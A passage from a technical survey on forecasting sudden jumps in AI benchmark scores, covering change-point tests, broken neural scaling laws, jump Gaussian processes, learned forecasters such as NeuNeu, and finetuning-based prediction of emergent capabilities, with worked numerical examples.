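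The same test can also indicate a break where there is none. Scores of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% lie on a straight line, yet the running total of their deviations from the mean is −25, −40, −45, −40, −25, 0, and the statistic is again about 2.6. The test compares a change of level with no change, so a steady trend counts as evidence of a break. Ghosh and Maiti similarly note that tests for sudden shifts are poorly suited to gradual changes in rainfall. They also note that the Buishand test is most sensitive in the middle of a series. Forecasters usually want to detect a change at the end, among the newest systems.

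Noise can also produce false breaks. A search over many positions will find one where chance errors resemble a bend, so the ordinary significance test, which assumes the position was chosen in advance, is too lenient. Researchers therefore simulate many series without a break and check how large the statistic gets by chance. Correlated errors make the problem worse, because successive saved copies of one model, for example, can all score a little high for the same reason, which looks like a new trend. Ghosh and Maiti extend their method to correlated errors, but they had 60 yearly totals for each of two districts, while a benchmark forecaster may have six scores.

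### Broken neural scaling laws

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a smooth piecewise formula for AI systems:

$$y = a + b x^{-c_0}\, B_1(x)\, B_2(x) \cdots B_n(x), \qquad B_i(x) = \bigl[1 + (x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\bigr]^{-c_i f_i}.$$

The output $y$ is a performance measure, often an error rate or a loss, and $x$ is compute, model size, amount of data or another measure of scale. Each of the $n$ breaks contributes one factor $B_i(x)$, and with no breaks the formula is an ordinary power law.

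- $a$ is the value that $y$ approaches at unlimited scale.
- $b$ sets the height of the first segment.
- $c_0$ is the steepness of the first segment when both axes are logarithmic.
- $c_i$ is the change in steepness at break $i$.
- $d_i$ is the position of break $i$.
- $f_i$ is the width of break $i$, and a smaller value makes it sharper.

Far below a break, $x/d_i$ is close to zero, so the factor $B_i(x)$ is close to 1 and the break has almost no effect. Far above it, the factor is close to $(x/d_i)^{-c_i}$, which steepens the power law by $c_i$. The formula has three parameters plus three for each break, so it has six with one break and nine with two.

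One example is the error rate on a four-option test, where guessing gives an error of 75%. The parameters are $a = 0$, $b = 75$, $c_0 = 0$ and $c_1 = 0.5$, with one break at $10^{23}$ FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Error with a sharp break ($f_1 = 0.1$) | Error with a smooth break ($f_1 = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | 75.0% | 71.5% |
| $10^{23}$ | 72.4% | 53.0% |
| $10^{24}$ | 23.7% | 22.6% |
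| $10^{25}$ | 7.5% | 7.5% |

The two curves nearly coincide above the break, but below it, improvement appears much earlier on the smooth curve. A model with a tenth of the break's compute already scores 3.5 points above chance if the break is smooth. If the break is sharp, even a model with half the break's compute scores only about 0.004 points above chance, which is too little for any practical test to detect.

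Caballero and colleagues tested the formula on published scaling curves, most of which show how an error rate or a loss falls as training data grow. They fitted it to results at smaller scales and predicted the results at larger ones. Their formula was the most accurate of five on 69% of 72 image-classification tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks. The next best formula came first on 14% of the image tasks and 10% of the language tasks.

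The broken law sometimes lost by a wide margin, which a count of wins does not show. For one image model on Caltech101, a set of pictures of everyday objects, its log error was 0.193, compared with 0.083 for a plain power law. Log error is roughly the error as a fraction of the true value. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on the same 72 image tasks and found an average log error of 0.041 for the broken law and 0.042 for an older formula that has a flat start but no breaks.

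That comparison may be a little unfair to the broken law. The code that Lee and colleagues received from its developers did not include the procedure for choosing the number of breaks, so they had to reconstruct it, and the results depend heavily on its details. On double descent curves, where the error falls, rises and falls again, the broken law's average log error ranged from 0.038 to 0.099 depending on which points they held out and whether they discarded the earliest ones.

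Caballero and colleagues point out that the formula can fit any smooth curve with enough segments, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for it. In most of their tests, the fitting data included the region around a break. The results support using the formula to continue a curve after its break has begun to show.

### What a sharp break hides

Caballero and colleagues tested the limit of their method on a small model that learned to add four-digit numbers. They varied the number of training examples from 144 to 1,008 and averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each size. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 examples. The formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately only if the data included runs with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times as many as at the break.

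Noise was part of the reason, but repeating the exercise with noise-free points calculated from the fitted formula still required points up to at least 415 examples, which is almost exactly where the break lies. So even unlimited training runs below a sharp break would not have been enough.

They conclude that no existing method can extrapolate past a sufficiently sharp break that lies well beyond the largest system measured. Scores from below a sharp break can also be useless for predicting scores above it, so they suggest sometimes discarding the earlier scores. Discarding the earlier scores is not always right, because in some of their other examples only one fitted point lay beyond the last break, and the earlier points supplied information that a single point could not.

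Caballero and colleagues worry that organisations with more compute will be able to measure more points than universities can, and will therefore forecast better.

### Too few systems for the formula

A one-break law has six parameters, and a family of language models rarely has many more than six sizes. Caballero and colleagues took published scores for eight sizes of GPT-3, fitted the law to the smallest seven and predicted the score of the largest, which was more than ten times the size of the next largest. This worked on some tasks, which they explain had little random variation between training runs. They say that forecasting many other tasks would require considerably more than seven points.

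*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores 49 models on how they behave in emotional-support conversations and uses the broken law to look for sudden changes between tiers of models. It counts a change as strong only if three methods agree: the broken law, a penalised search for change points, and a search for an elbow in a flexible curve. This is a sensible precaution against false breaks, but the methods all use the same scores, so one unusual model can distort all three results.

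The 49 models form 34 tiers in eight families, or about four tiers per family, and four scores cannot determine six parameters. If a family has only three sizes, two straight lines that meet at the middle size fit its scores exactly, so the family would appear to have a break unless all three scores lay on one line. Pooling families gives a forecaster more points, but a difference between developers may then look like an effect of scale.

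An average can also hide a break in one of its parts. Huang and colleagues found that between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, while the average over nine kinds of behaviour fell by only 0.32. An instruction to listen instead of solving the problem raised GPT-5's score by 3.46 points, so the model had not lost the ability.

### A distribution over continuations

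Fitting one curve gives one forecast, even when many curves fit the data equally well. Lee and colleagues address this with a prior-data fitted network, a neural network trained on simulated data to make predictions. Given the points observed so far, the network returns a probability distribution for each later point.

To make a training example, a program draws a random curve. Some curves fall smoothly, others have one to three breaks between falling segments, and others fall, rise and fall again. The program adds noise and cuts the curve at some point. The network takes the part before the cut as input and learns to assign high probability to the part after it. Lee and colleagues trained the network on 1.6 million simulated curves, which took about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor. The trained network forecasts the rest of a new curve in a single pass, without a separate step to choose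 the number of breaks.

They tested it on real curves of error rates and losses. The table gives average log errors.

| Curves | Network | Broken law | Older formula with a flat start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 image-classification curves | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| 44 language curves | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 192 training curves of language models | 0.027 | 0.100 | 0.041 |
| 16 double-descent curves | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.091 |

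The network had the lowest average error on all four sets. It did better than the broken law on double descent because, if the error is rising at the last observed point, the broken law continues the rise indefinitely, whereas the simulated curves all turn down again. Lee and colleagues also adjusted the simulator by hand until its curves resembled real ones from various fields, which probably helped.

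Calibration measures whether stated probabilities are right, for example whether 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Lee and colleagues square the gap between the stated and actual frequencies and average it over many confidence levels. The network was the best calibrated of the methods they compared on three of the four sets, but its calibration was not good in absolute terms. Its values ranged from 0.05 to 0.11, and their square roots imply typical gaps of about 23 to 34 percentage points. If the network was overconfident, a 23-point gap would mean that its 90% intervals contained the true value only about 67% of the time.

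The forecasts also depend on which breaks the simulator produces. Lee and colleagues retrained the network with different simulators.

| Simulated curves | Error on image curves | Error on language curves | Error on double descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breaks | 0.038 | 0.015 | 0.071 |
| Breaks between falling segments | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.051 |
| Breaks and rising segments | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.033 |

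Adding breaks improved the forecasts for image curves and double descent. It did not reduce the errors on language curves, and adding rising segments increased them by about a quarter. Lee and colleagues think the language curves are simple enough that the extra possibilities hinder the network. A forecaster can't know which kind of curve the next benchmark will produce.

They did not vary how often breaks occur, but a small example shows why the frequency matters. Suppose scores on a benchmark have stayed at 25%. The next system will score 60% if a sharp break lies just ahead and 25% if not. Both possibilities fit the past scores equally well, so those scores provide no evidence for one over the other. A forecaster who assumes a 5% chance of a break will therefore report a 5% chance of a 60% score, and one who assumes 40% will report 40%.

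The data help show whether a break has occurred once the expected scores with and without a break differ. Suppose a slightly larger system scores 29%, with a measurement error of about 2 points, and that its expected score with a break was 31%. This result is about 4.5 times as probable with a break as without one. Applying the same rule to this evidence, the first forecaster raises the probability of a break from 5% to 19% and the second raises it from 40% to 75%, so they still disagree widely.

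Lee and colleagues also built in an assumption that limits the network's use for forecasting jumps. When a simulated curve has several falling segments, the program cuts it only in the last one. The network is therefore never trained on curves where the error is already falling at the cut and later breaks into a steeper fall. They made this choice because almost anything could happen after an unseen break, and allowing for it would make forecasts too vague and less accurate on average. The network can still predict a first fall after a flat start, because one of its single-segment formulas has that shape. But its intervals largely leave out a sudden acceleration in steady progress, the kind of break the next method is designed to detect.

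### Detecting faster progress

Ho and colleagues use a piecewise model to detect breaks soon after they happen, not to predict them. They fit two straight lines to their score model's capability estimates for frontier systems against release date, and estimate the position of the break from the data. They count the break as an acceleration if the second slope is at least twice the first.

The first test used simulated benchmark scores, in which the true date of the change was known. With moderate noise and all systems speeding up, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. Increasing the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all systems accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

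The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If a real acceleration occurred in one of ten periods and the method always detected it, the other nine periods would produce about 3.4 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it as a prompt for further investigation.

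On real data, the fit placed a break in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 units a year after it, which is 1.95 times as fast. This ratio is just short of the study's threshold of two, so the break does not count as a detection.

Forecasts depend heavily on which growth rate is used. On the invented benchmark with difficulty 3 and slope 4, a system one year beyond GPT-5 would score 50% at the pre-break rate and about 80% at the post-break rate. The single trend of 0.55 units a year, which averages over both periods, gives 69%.

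Later analyses agree that progress became faster but differ on the date. Epoch AI reports that its index, which rescales the capability estimates to larger numbers, grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. It extended the data back to December 2021 and warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, which affects the earlier growth rate most. The research organisation METR tracks a different measure, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete half the time. On that measure, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

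Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the index. Either the acceleration began for another reason or the estimated date is several months off. An error of that size would not be surprising with so few frontier systems on each side of the break.

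The change may also have been more gradual than a single break allows, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge in their summary. If progress sped up steadily and the systems were evenly spread over time, the best single break would fall in the middle of the data, whatever period the data covered. The extended index ran from December 2021 to late 2025, so its midpoint is around December 2023, close to the estimated date.

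Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which accelerates continuously, to four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of faster progress since 2023, and two separate straight lines predicted those three best. This favours a fairly abrupt change, and the new rate has lasted. Epoch AI later estimated that the frontier had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

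## How do locally fitted models handle a jump?

A locally fitted model bases each prediction mainly on nearby observations, so scores from well before a jump have little influence on predictions after it. The forecaster does not need a formula for the whole curve or a guess at the number of breaks. But each prediction relies on fewer observations, and if none of them come from beyond the jump, the model continues the old trend just as a global one would.

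### Local regression

To predict the score at an input $z_*$, local regression gives each observed score a weight that shrinks with its distance from $z_*$. It then fits a straight line by minimising

$$\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(y_i - b_0 - b_1(z_i - z_*)\bigr)^2, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(z_i - z_*)^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

The prediction is $b_0$, the height of the line at $z_*$. The bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly the weights shrink. The procedure fits a new line for each $z_*$, so the predictions together can trace a curve.

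The six invented scores stay at 25% up to $z = 23$, then rise to 45% and 65%, and the true value at $z = 26$ is 85%. With $h = 1$, the score at $z = 25$ gets a weight of 0.61 and the score at $z = 22$ gets 0.0003, so the prediction is almost exactly 85%. With $h = 2$, the flat scores get more weight and the prediction falls to 76%.

A simpler version gives equal weight to the nearest few scores and ignores the rest. The table shows what a line through the last few scores predicts at $z = 26$. The last column shows the typical error that 2 points of random noise in each score would add.

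| Scores in the window | Prediction at $z = 26$ | Systematic error | Typical chance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last two | 85% | 0 points | 4.5 points |
| Last three | 85% | 0 points | 3.1 points |
| Last four | 75% | −10 points | 2.4 points |
| Last five | 67% | −18 points | 2.1 points |
| All six | 61% | −24 points | 1.9 points |

Statisticians call the systematic error "bias" and the spread due to chance "variance". A wide window averages out more noise but includes scores that follow a different rule. Three scores are best here because that window reaches back exactly to the break. The four-score window would have a smaller total error only if the noise exceeded about 11 points per score.

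In practice the forecaster doesn't know where the break is, but can compare windows by hiding a known score and predicting it from earlier ones. With the 65% hidden, a line through the previous two scores predicts 65%, a line through three predicts 52% and a line through four predicts 45%, which favours a short window. The check works because the 45% already lies beyond the break. If the forecaster had hidden the 45% instead, every window would have given the same prediction of 25%.

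Flowers, Franck and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes*, automated a similar check for Gaussian processes. For each prediction, their program finds the nearest training point, hides its value, and predicts that value from the point's 12 nearest neighbours, then 13, and so on up to 160. It then makes the actual prediction with whichever number worked best. On a test surface with a jump, it chose 43 neighbours for one location far from the jump and 14 for one close to it. Flowers and colleagues explain that if a function varies in the same way everywhere, more data always improve the prediction on average. The extra variance from a small window is therefore justified only where the function's behaviour changes.

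The minimum of 12 points also matters, because a Gaussian process fitted to fewer has little data to constrain it, and few language model families have that many sizes.

### Splitting the inputs into regions

A jump happens at a point when there is one input, and along a line or curve when there are two, such as training compute and the amount of training data. Engineers often encounter surfaces with such jumps. For example, the yield of a chemical process can stay near zero over a wide range of temperatures and gas mixtures and then rise suddenly.

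An ordinary Gaussian process smooths over such jumps and can miss other patterns too. Flowers and colleagues fitted an ordinary Gaussian process to 100 points from a sine wave raised by 10 units between $x = 50$ and $x = 70$, and it treated the wave as noise. A local Gaussian process, which used only the 25 nearest points for each prediction, recovered the wave away from the jumps but was less accurate near them, where the nearest points came from both levels.

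Gramacy and Lee's treed Gaussian process (2008) divides the input space with a series of cuts, each at one value of one input, and fits a separate Gaussian process in each resulting region. A sampling procedure estimates the cuts and the Gaussian processes together (Park, 2021, *Gaussian Process Model for Estimating Piecewise Continuous Regression Functions*). Park objects that cuts parallel to the axes follow a curved boundary poorly and can leave many small regions with very little data. The sampling is also slow.

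These objections matter less when compute is the only input, since every possible cut is then a value of compute, and a treed Gaussian process is a piecewise model with curves in place of lines. But even after a cut, the forecast falls back towards a mean instead of continuing the trend. Suppose the method separates the 45% and 65% from the four flat scores and fits a Gaussian process to those two, with their average of 55% as the prior mean and a length scale of 1. Without noise, the prediction is 67% at $z = 26$ and 58% at $z = 27$. The old scores no longer pull the forecast towards 35%, but it is still 18 points too low at $z = 26$.

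### The jump Gaussian process

Park's jump Gaussian process uses only data from the neighbourhood of the point to be predicted, instead of dividing the whole input space. It estimates where a boundary might cross that neighbourhood and predicts from the data on the same side as the point.

1. Select the training points nearest to the test point, for example the nearest 25.
2. Fit a flat plane to their values. Near a jump, the direction in which the plane is steepest is roughly perpendicular to the boundary, so it provides a first guess at the boundary's orientation.
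3. Slide a straight boundary along that direction to find the position that makes the observed values most probable.
4. Give each side its own Gaussian process, with its own mean, and set the covariance between points on opposite sides to zero.
5. Adjust the boundary and both Gaussian processes together to make the observed values more probable still.
6. Fit one ordinary Gaussian process to all the neighbours as well, and keep it instead if it explains them better.
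7. If the boundary stays, predict from the neighbours on the test point's side alone.

The covariance in the fourth step is

$$k_J(x, x') = \begin{cases} k_*(x, x') & \text{if both points are on the test point's side} \\ k_o(x, x') & \text{if both are on the other side} \\ 0 & \text{if the boundary separates them,} \end{cases}$$

where $k_*$ and $k_o$ are ordinary covariance functions. The boundary itself is the set of points where $\beta_0 + \beta^{\top} x = 0$, and the sign of that expression says which side a point is on. A sign changes abruptly, which would defeat the usual fitting methods, so Park replaces it with a very steep but smooth curve.

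The sixth step protects predictions far from any jump. There, discarding half of the neighbours would increase the variance without reducing the bias.

Park tested the method on four simulated surfaces with two inputs, each with 500 noisy training points. Near a boundary, the average error was about half that of a local Gaussian process without the split. Further away, the two methods gave similar predictions. Relative to each method's predicted uncertainty, the errors were about the same size for both, but they varied more for the jump version. The method also did less well at sharp corners and in a narrow strip between two other regions, because one straight line can't separate the data there.

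### Finding the level first

Flowers, Park and colleagues replaced the joint estimation with separate steps that standard software can perform. Their modular version first sorts the observed outputs into a high and a low group, ignoring the inputs. A classifier then learns to predict the group from the inputs. Finally, a Gaussian process takes the classifier's predicted probability as an extra input. Two points on opposite sides of a jump differ in that input, so the Gaussian process treats them as far apart.

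Five methods were compared on three simulated surfaces and on a simulation of transport vehicles in a semiconductor factory, with a random tenth of the data hidden each time. The modular version had the lowest error in 96 of 100 trials on one surface, 76 of 100 on another and 27 of 30 on the third. It also had the lowest error in 95 of 100 trials on the factory data, but by a small margin.

The factory data also show that local methods do poorly when data are sparse. The data set's about 9,500 observations were spread over four inputs, so a test point's nearest neighbour could be quite far away and unrepresentative. The purely local methods did worse than an ordinary Gaussian process fitted to all the data, so Flowers and colleagues used a global fit in the last step. A forecaster with a few dozen language models described by compute, data and release date has far sparser coverage.

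Sorting outputs into two groups suits the addition models that Zhao and colleagues trained, which clustered into those that mostly failed and those that mostly succeeded. A classifier could estimate the chance of success at each size. The approach suits the six invented scores badly, because the 45% and 65% would probably form the high group, and the true value at $z = 26$ is 85%, which belongs to neither group.

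### Treating the other side as outliers

*Mind the Jumps* (Adjetey and She, 2025) uses a robust local Gaussian process that treats neighbours from the wrong side of a jump as outliers, without drawing a boundary. The method can correct each neighbour's value separately, which removes that neighbour's influence on the fit, but it can correct at most $q$ neighbours. By default, $q$ is the number of neighbours whose values lie unusually far from the median.

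Choosing $q$ involves the same compromise as choosing the window. The table gives absolute errors for three kinds of test point on simulated surfaces.

| Largest share of neighbours treated as outliers | Far from a boundary | Near a simple boundary | Near a complex boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 1.80 | 2.85 |
| 20% | 0.41 | 0.18 | 1.03 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Chosen from the data | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

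Removing more points increases the error far from a boundary, where those points are useful, but sharply reduces it near one, where they are misleading.

The robust method's lead was smaller on real data. In 52 experiments on growing carbon nanotubes, its mean squared error was 1.05, compared with 1.10 for both the treed Gaussian process and the jump Gaussian process with a straight boundary. On electron-microscope images, it tied with the jump Gaussian process at 0.14, ahead of the treed Gaussian process at 0.18. On protein measurements from cancer cells, the treed Gaussian process had about 6% lower error than the robust method.

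The robust method handles many inputs better than jump Gaussian processes do. On simulated surfaces with 10 inputs and 100 training points, its mean squared error was 5.57, compared with 7.62 and 7.71 for two jump Gaussian processes. The jump Gaussian processes became unstable with 25 or more inputs, but the robust method still ran with 500.

The method's central assumption is that most of the neighbours are on the same side of a jump as the test point. This can fail badly just after benchmark scores jump. For all six invented scores, the default rule finds a median of 25% and flags the two scores that differ from it, 45% and 65%. The method would then most likely discard the only evidence of the jump and predict about 25%. If the forecaster supplied only the last four scores, the rule would flag nothing.

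### A comparison with a quantile network

Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates*, tested whether a neural network could replace these specialised Gaussian processes. Their quantile network takes an input and a probability, such as 90%, and returns the value that the output should fall below with that probability. Repeating this for many probabilities gives a full predictive distribution, which need not be a bell curve and can be wider near a jump than elsewhere.

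They ran the modular jump Gaussian process and the network on three of Flowers and colleagues' data sets, with 20 random splits each. They also tried adding the modular method's extra input, the predicted probability of being on the high level, to the network. The table gives the root mean squared error for outputs scaled from 0 to 1.

| Data | Modular jump Gaussian process | Quantile network | Quantile network with level input |
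|---|---|---|---|
| Curved boundary ("Phantom") | 0.053 | 0.095 | 0.044 |
| Star-shaped boundary | 0.085 | 0.124 | 0.059 |
| Factory transport | 0.027 | 0.024 | not tested |

Where the jump was sharp, the plain network did clearly worse than the jump Gaussian process, and the network with the level input did better than both. In the factory, where the change is more gradual, the plain network was slightly ahead. So knowing which side of the boundary a point was on mattered more than the choice between a network and a Gaussian process.

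Polson and Sokolov measured how much the quality of that information matters. They evaluated predictions on the Phantom surface using the continuous ranked probability score, an error measure that penalises predictive distributions that are misplaced or too wide. The error was 0.009 with a classifier that identified the correct side of the jump 99.98% of the time, and 0.024 with one that was right 82% of the time.

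The network's 90% intervals contained the true value in about 89% to 91% of cases on these data. However, Polson and Sokolov warn that neural networks' uncertainty estimates are usually too narrow in regions with little training data. Forecasts for larger systems always fall in such regions.

### Which side is the next system on?

All of these tests mainly measure interpolation, so a point near a jump usually has neighbours on both sides of the jump, and the methods can learn the boundary's position from the data. They are good at avoiding predictions that fall between two levels when both levels have already appeared in the data.

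Forecasters extrapolating to a larger model have data only from smaller ones. If every measured model has scored 25%, the treed version makes no split, the jump version keeps the ordinary Gaussian process, and the modular version identifies only one level. All three then predict about 25% for the next model, provided their prior mean comes from the data. If the data include a jump, the methods assign a larger model to the same region as the largest measured models. This assumes that the region extends that far, but the data can't rule out another boundary just beyond the largest measured model.

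None of the four papers (Park; Flowers and colleagues; Adjetey and She; Polson and Sokolov) tests its method on AI benchmark scores. The methods could help estimate the score of an untested model that falls between two measured ones, or locate a boundary in a large table of models described by size and training data. The published results don't show how well the methods would forecast a stronger system's score.

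### Grouping questions by difficulty

A forecaster can also fit locally by grouping similar questions in a benchmark, rather than by giving more weight to similar systems. The forecaster fits a curve to each group and averages the forecasts, weighting each by the number of questions in its group. PassUntil's developers proposed the extreme version, with a separate curve for each question. Curves fitted to larger groups are less precise about each question but less noisy.

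Grouping questions can reveal changes that the overall score hides. In this invented example, half the questions on a four-option test are easier than the rest.

| Questions | $z = 22$ | $z = 23$ | $z = 24$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier half | 27% | 31% | 35% |
| Harder half | 23% | 19% | 15% |
| Whole test | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The overall score stays near chance because larger models do better on the easier half of the test and worse on the harder half. Scores on the harder half can fall below chance if the models increasingly choose the same tempting wrong answers. Once they stop doing so, the harder half no longer cancels the gains on the easier half, and the overall score begins to rise.

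The groups do not show when that will happen. Extending both trends to $z = 25$ gives 39% for the easier half and 11% for the harder half, so the whole test stays at 25%. The whole test would reach 27% if the harder half stopped falling at 15%, and 32% if the harder half recovered to the chance level. A forecaster who expects a recovery must assume the harder questions will follow a U-shaped curve, perhaps because other difficult questions did so earlier.

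The forecaster also needs a measure of difficulty that does not come from the scores used in the fit. Suppose ten models guess on every four-option question. On about 8% of the questions, at least five of the ten will be right by luck. Those questions would look fairly easy, yet the next guessing model would still get only about 25% of them right. The forecaster can avoid this error by measuring difficulty on a separate set of models, or by rating what each question requires, as Zhou and colleagues did.

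Some groups of questions have no usable trend because every system scores at chance on them. Leaving them out makes the remaining curves more regular, but the benchmark score still includes them. Suppose a forecaster predicts a score of 90% on 60 of 100 questions and leaves out the other 40. If systems keep guessing on those 40 and get a quarter of them right, the score on the whole test is 64%. If systems learn to answer them all, it is 94%. Most of the uncertainty about a jump is therefore in the questions the forecaster left out, and predicting the other 60 accurately does not reduce it.

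### Learning continuations from real training runs

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind PassUntil) presents NeuNeu, a neural network that predicts a language model's later benchmark scores from the early part of its training. It uses neither a fixed formula nor a window. NeuNeu learned from real curves, whereas Lee and colleagues' network learned from simulated curves whose breaks the researchers had designed.

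NeuNeu takes two kinds of input. The first is a model's past scores on a benchmark, with the amount of compute between them. Using these gaps instead of total compute lets NeuNeu apply the same pattern to models of different sizes. The second is the probability that the model currently assigns to each of 256,000 words in a sample of text. The average loss reduces these probabilities to a single number, but two models with the same average can be good at predicting different words.

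The output is five values that the future score should fall below with probabilities of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The middle value is the forecast, and the outer two form an 80% interval.

The training data came from 144 public training runs, one for each combination of six model sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and 24 collections of text. With 66 benchmark tasks per run, this gave 9,504 curves. The researchers randomly removed 40% of the past scores so that the network would also work when scores were missing.

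For the tests, NeuNeu received the first 20% of a new training run and predicted the scores over the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that convert loss into a score. The table gives the average errors, in points, on four of the tests.

| Method | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | MMLU | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in the training data | 6.6 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
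| Logistic curve | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Broken neural scaling law | 2.9 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Network with past scores only | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| NeuNeu | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.3 |

The comparison favours the logistic curve and the broken law in one way, because the researchers gave both of them the model's true future loss. But it also favours NeuNeu, which received the new model's own early scores, while the two formulas relied on a relation between loss and score fitted to other models. This advantage probably explains part of the gap. Hu and colleagues estimate that about 90% of NeuNeu's improvement over the logistic curve came from using a network with past scores, and the rest from the probabilities of individual words.

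Early scores alone don't guarantee a good forecast. An earlier network also received the new model's early scores, but it had learned from artificial learning curves and did only about as well as the logistic curve. Learning from real language-model runs seems to have helped the later network.

### Unfamiliar models and unseen jumps

Among the methods compared, NeuNeu also had the lowest average error on models unlike those in its training data, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which has a different internal design. On these two families, the errors of the logistic curve and the broken law were about four times as large as they were on new runs of familiar models. When the researchers withheld 13 of the 66 tasks from training, NeuNeu's error on them did not increase, and it was lower than that of logistic curves fitted to those tasks.

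NeuNeu's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the true scores, close to the target. It correctly predicted which of two training runs would end with the higher score on a task 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curve and 50% for random guessing.

These averages are weak evidence about jumps, because a rare jump hardly affects them. If one curve in 50 jumped by 40 points and the forecast missed it completely, the average error would rise by only 0.8 points. Similarly, an 80% interval can have the right overall coverage even if most of the misses occur on the few curves that jump.

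The error on MMLU was small, but many of the MMLU curves were probably close to flat, so a forecast of no change would have been nearly right. Du and colleagues found that the largest Pythia model never did better than chance on that test, and most of the other models in NeuNeu's tests had no more than 1 billion parameters.

The tests also covered only multiple-choice tasks, and Hu and colleagues expect that tasks with written answers may behave differently. NeuNeu worked on models 12 times larger than any in its training data, but it was always given data from the first fifth of the new model's training, and it cannot make a forecast for a model whose training has not begun.

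## Can a jump be forecast before the score moves?

Researchers have forecast some jumps using only models that still scored at or near chance, though in each case other models had already learned the skill. A flat score doesn't show where it will rise, so they needed other evidence. Some helped weak models until they succeeded, then estimated what would happen without the help. Others looked for a change inside the network that comes before the skill. Researchers can also sample repeatedly, as in PassUntil, when the success rate is tiny but above zero.

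### Finetuning weak models on the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that finetuning models, or training them further on examples of a single task, makes the jump in scores appear in weaker models. The scores still stay flat and then rise, but the rise begins at a higher pretraining loss, and more finetuning data moves it to an even higher loss.

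They describe the score as a flat line followed by a sloping one,

$$\hat{y} = B + A\max(E - L,\ 0),$$

where $L$ is the pretraining loss, $B$ is the floor, $A$ is the slope and $E$ is the loss at which the rise begins. With $D$ finetuning examples, that point is

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants. The aim is to predict $E$ for a model without finetuning, but the logarithm of zero is undefined. Snell and colleagues therefore set $D$ to the number of worked examples in the model's prompt, which was five to seven.

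For example, suppose $k = 0.01$, $\alpha = 2$ and $C = 1.8$, with natural logarithms. The rise begins at a loss of 2.28 with 1,000 finetuning examples, 2.01 with 100 and 1.83 with five. A forecaster whose best model has a loss of 1.95 can observe the rise with 1,000 or 100 examples, but has to extrapolate to predict where it begins with five.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, and used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions to find where the rise actually began. They tested MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. The table gives the errors in nats, the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms.

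| Benchmark | Error in the predicted loss | Furthest successful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.022 nats | 3.9 times the compute |
| MMLU | 0.041 nats | 4.3 times the compute |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 nats | 1.9 times the compute |
| CoLA | 0.064 nats | 2.3 times the compute |

For the last column, they removed the most-trained copies from the fit and counted a forecast as successful if its error was at most 0.1 nats. That limit is generous. In Meta's Llama 2 family, 0.1 nats separates the 13-billion-parameter model from the 34-billion one, which took about 2.6 times as much compute to train. If OpenLLaMA is similar, a forecast counted as successful could misplace the jump by a factor of compute almost as large as the factor by which it looks ahead.

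Another weakness of the GSM8K result is that, judging by the larger models, the last three copies used in the fit were already just past the start of the rise, although they scored below 3%. Snell and colleagues reply that nobody could have known this without the larger models, and that forecasts without these copies can also be accurate. Removing three copies gave an error of 0.110 nats, just over the limit, while removing four gave 0.044. The figure of 3.9 times the compute is based on the earliest successful forecast and doesn't account for the failure after it.

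Small changes in the data could also change the forecasts greatly. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out the last copy raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. On two of the four tasks, the 90% interval was too narrow to include the true point. The rise came later than the interval on MMLU and earlier on CoLA. Forecasting a rise too late is the worse mistake if someone is relying on the forecast to prepare.

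Snell and colleagues also forecast a jump that no Llama 2 model had reached. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. They predicted that the rise would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because Meta released no Llama 2 model of that size. They warn that finetuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

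### Giving hints instead of training

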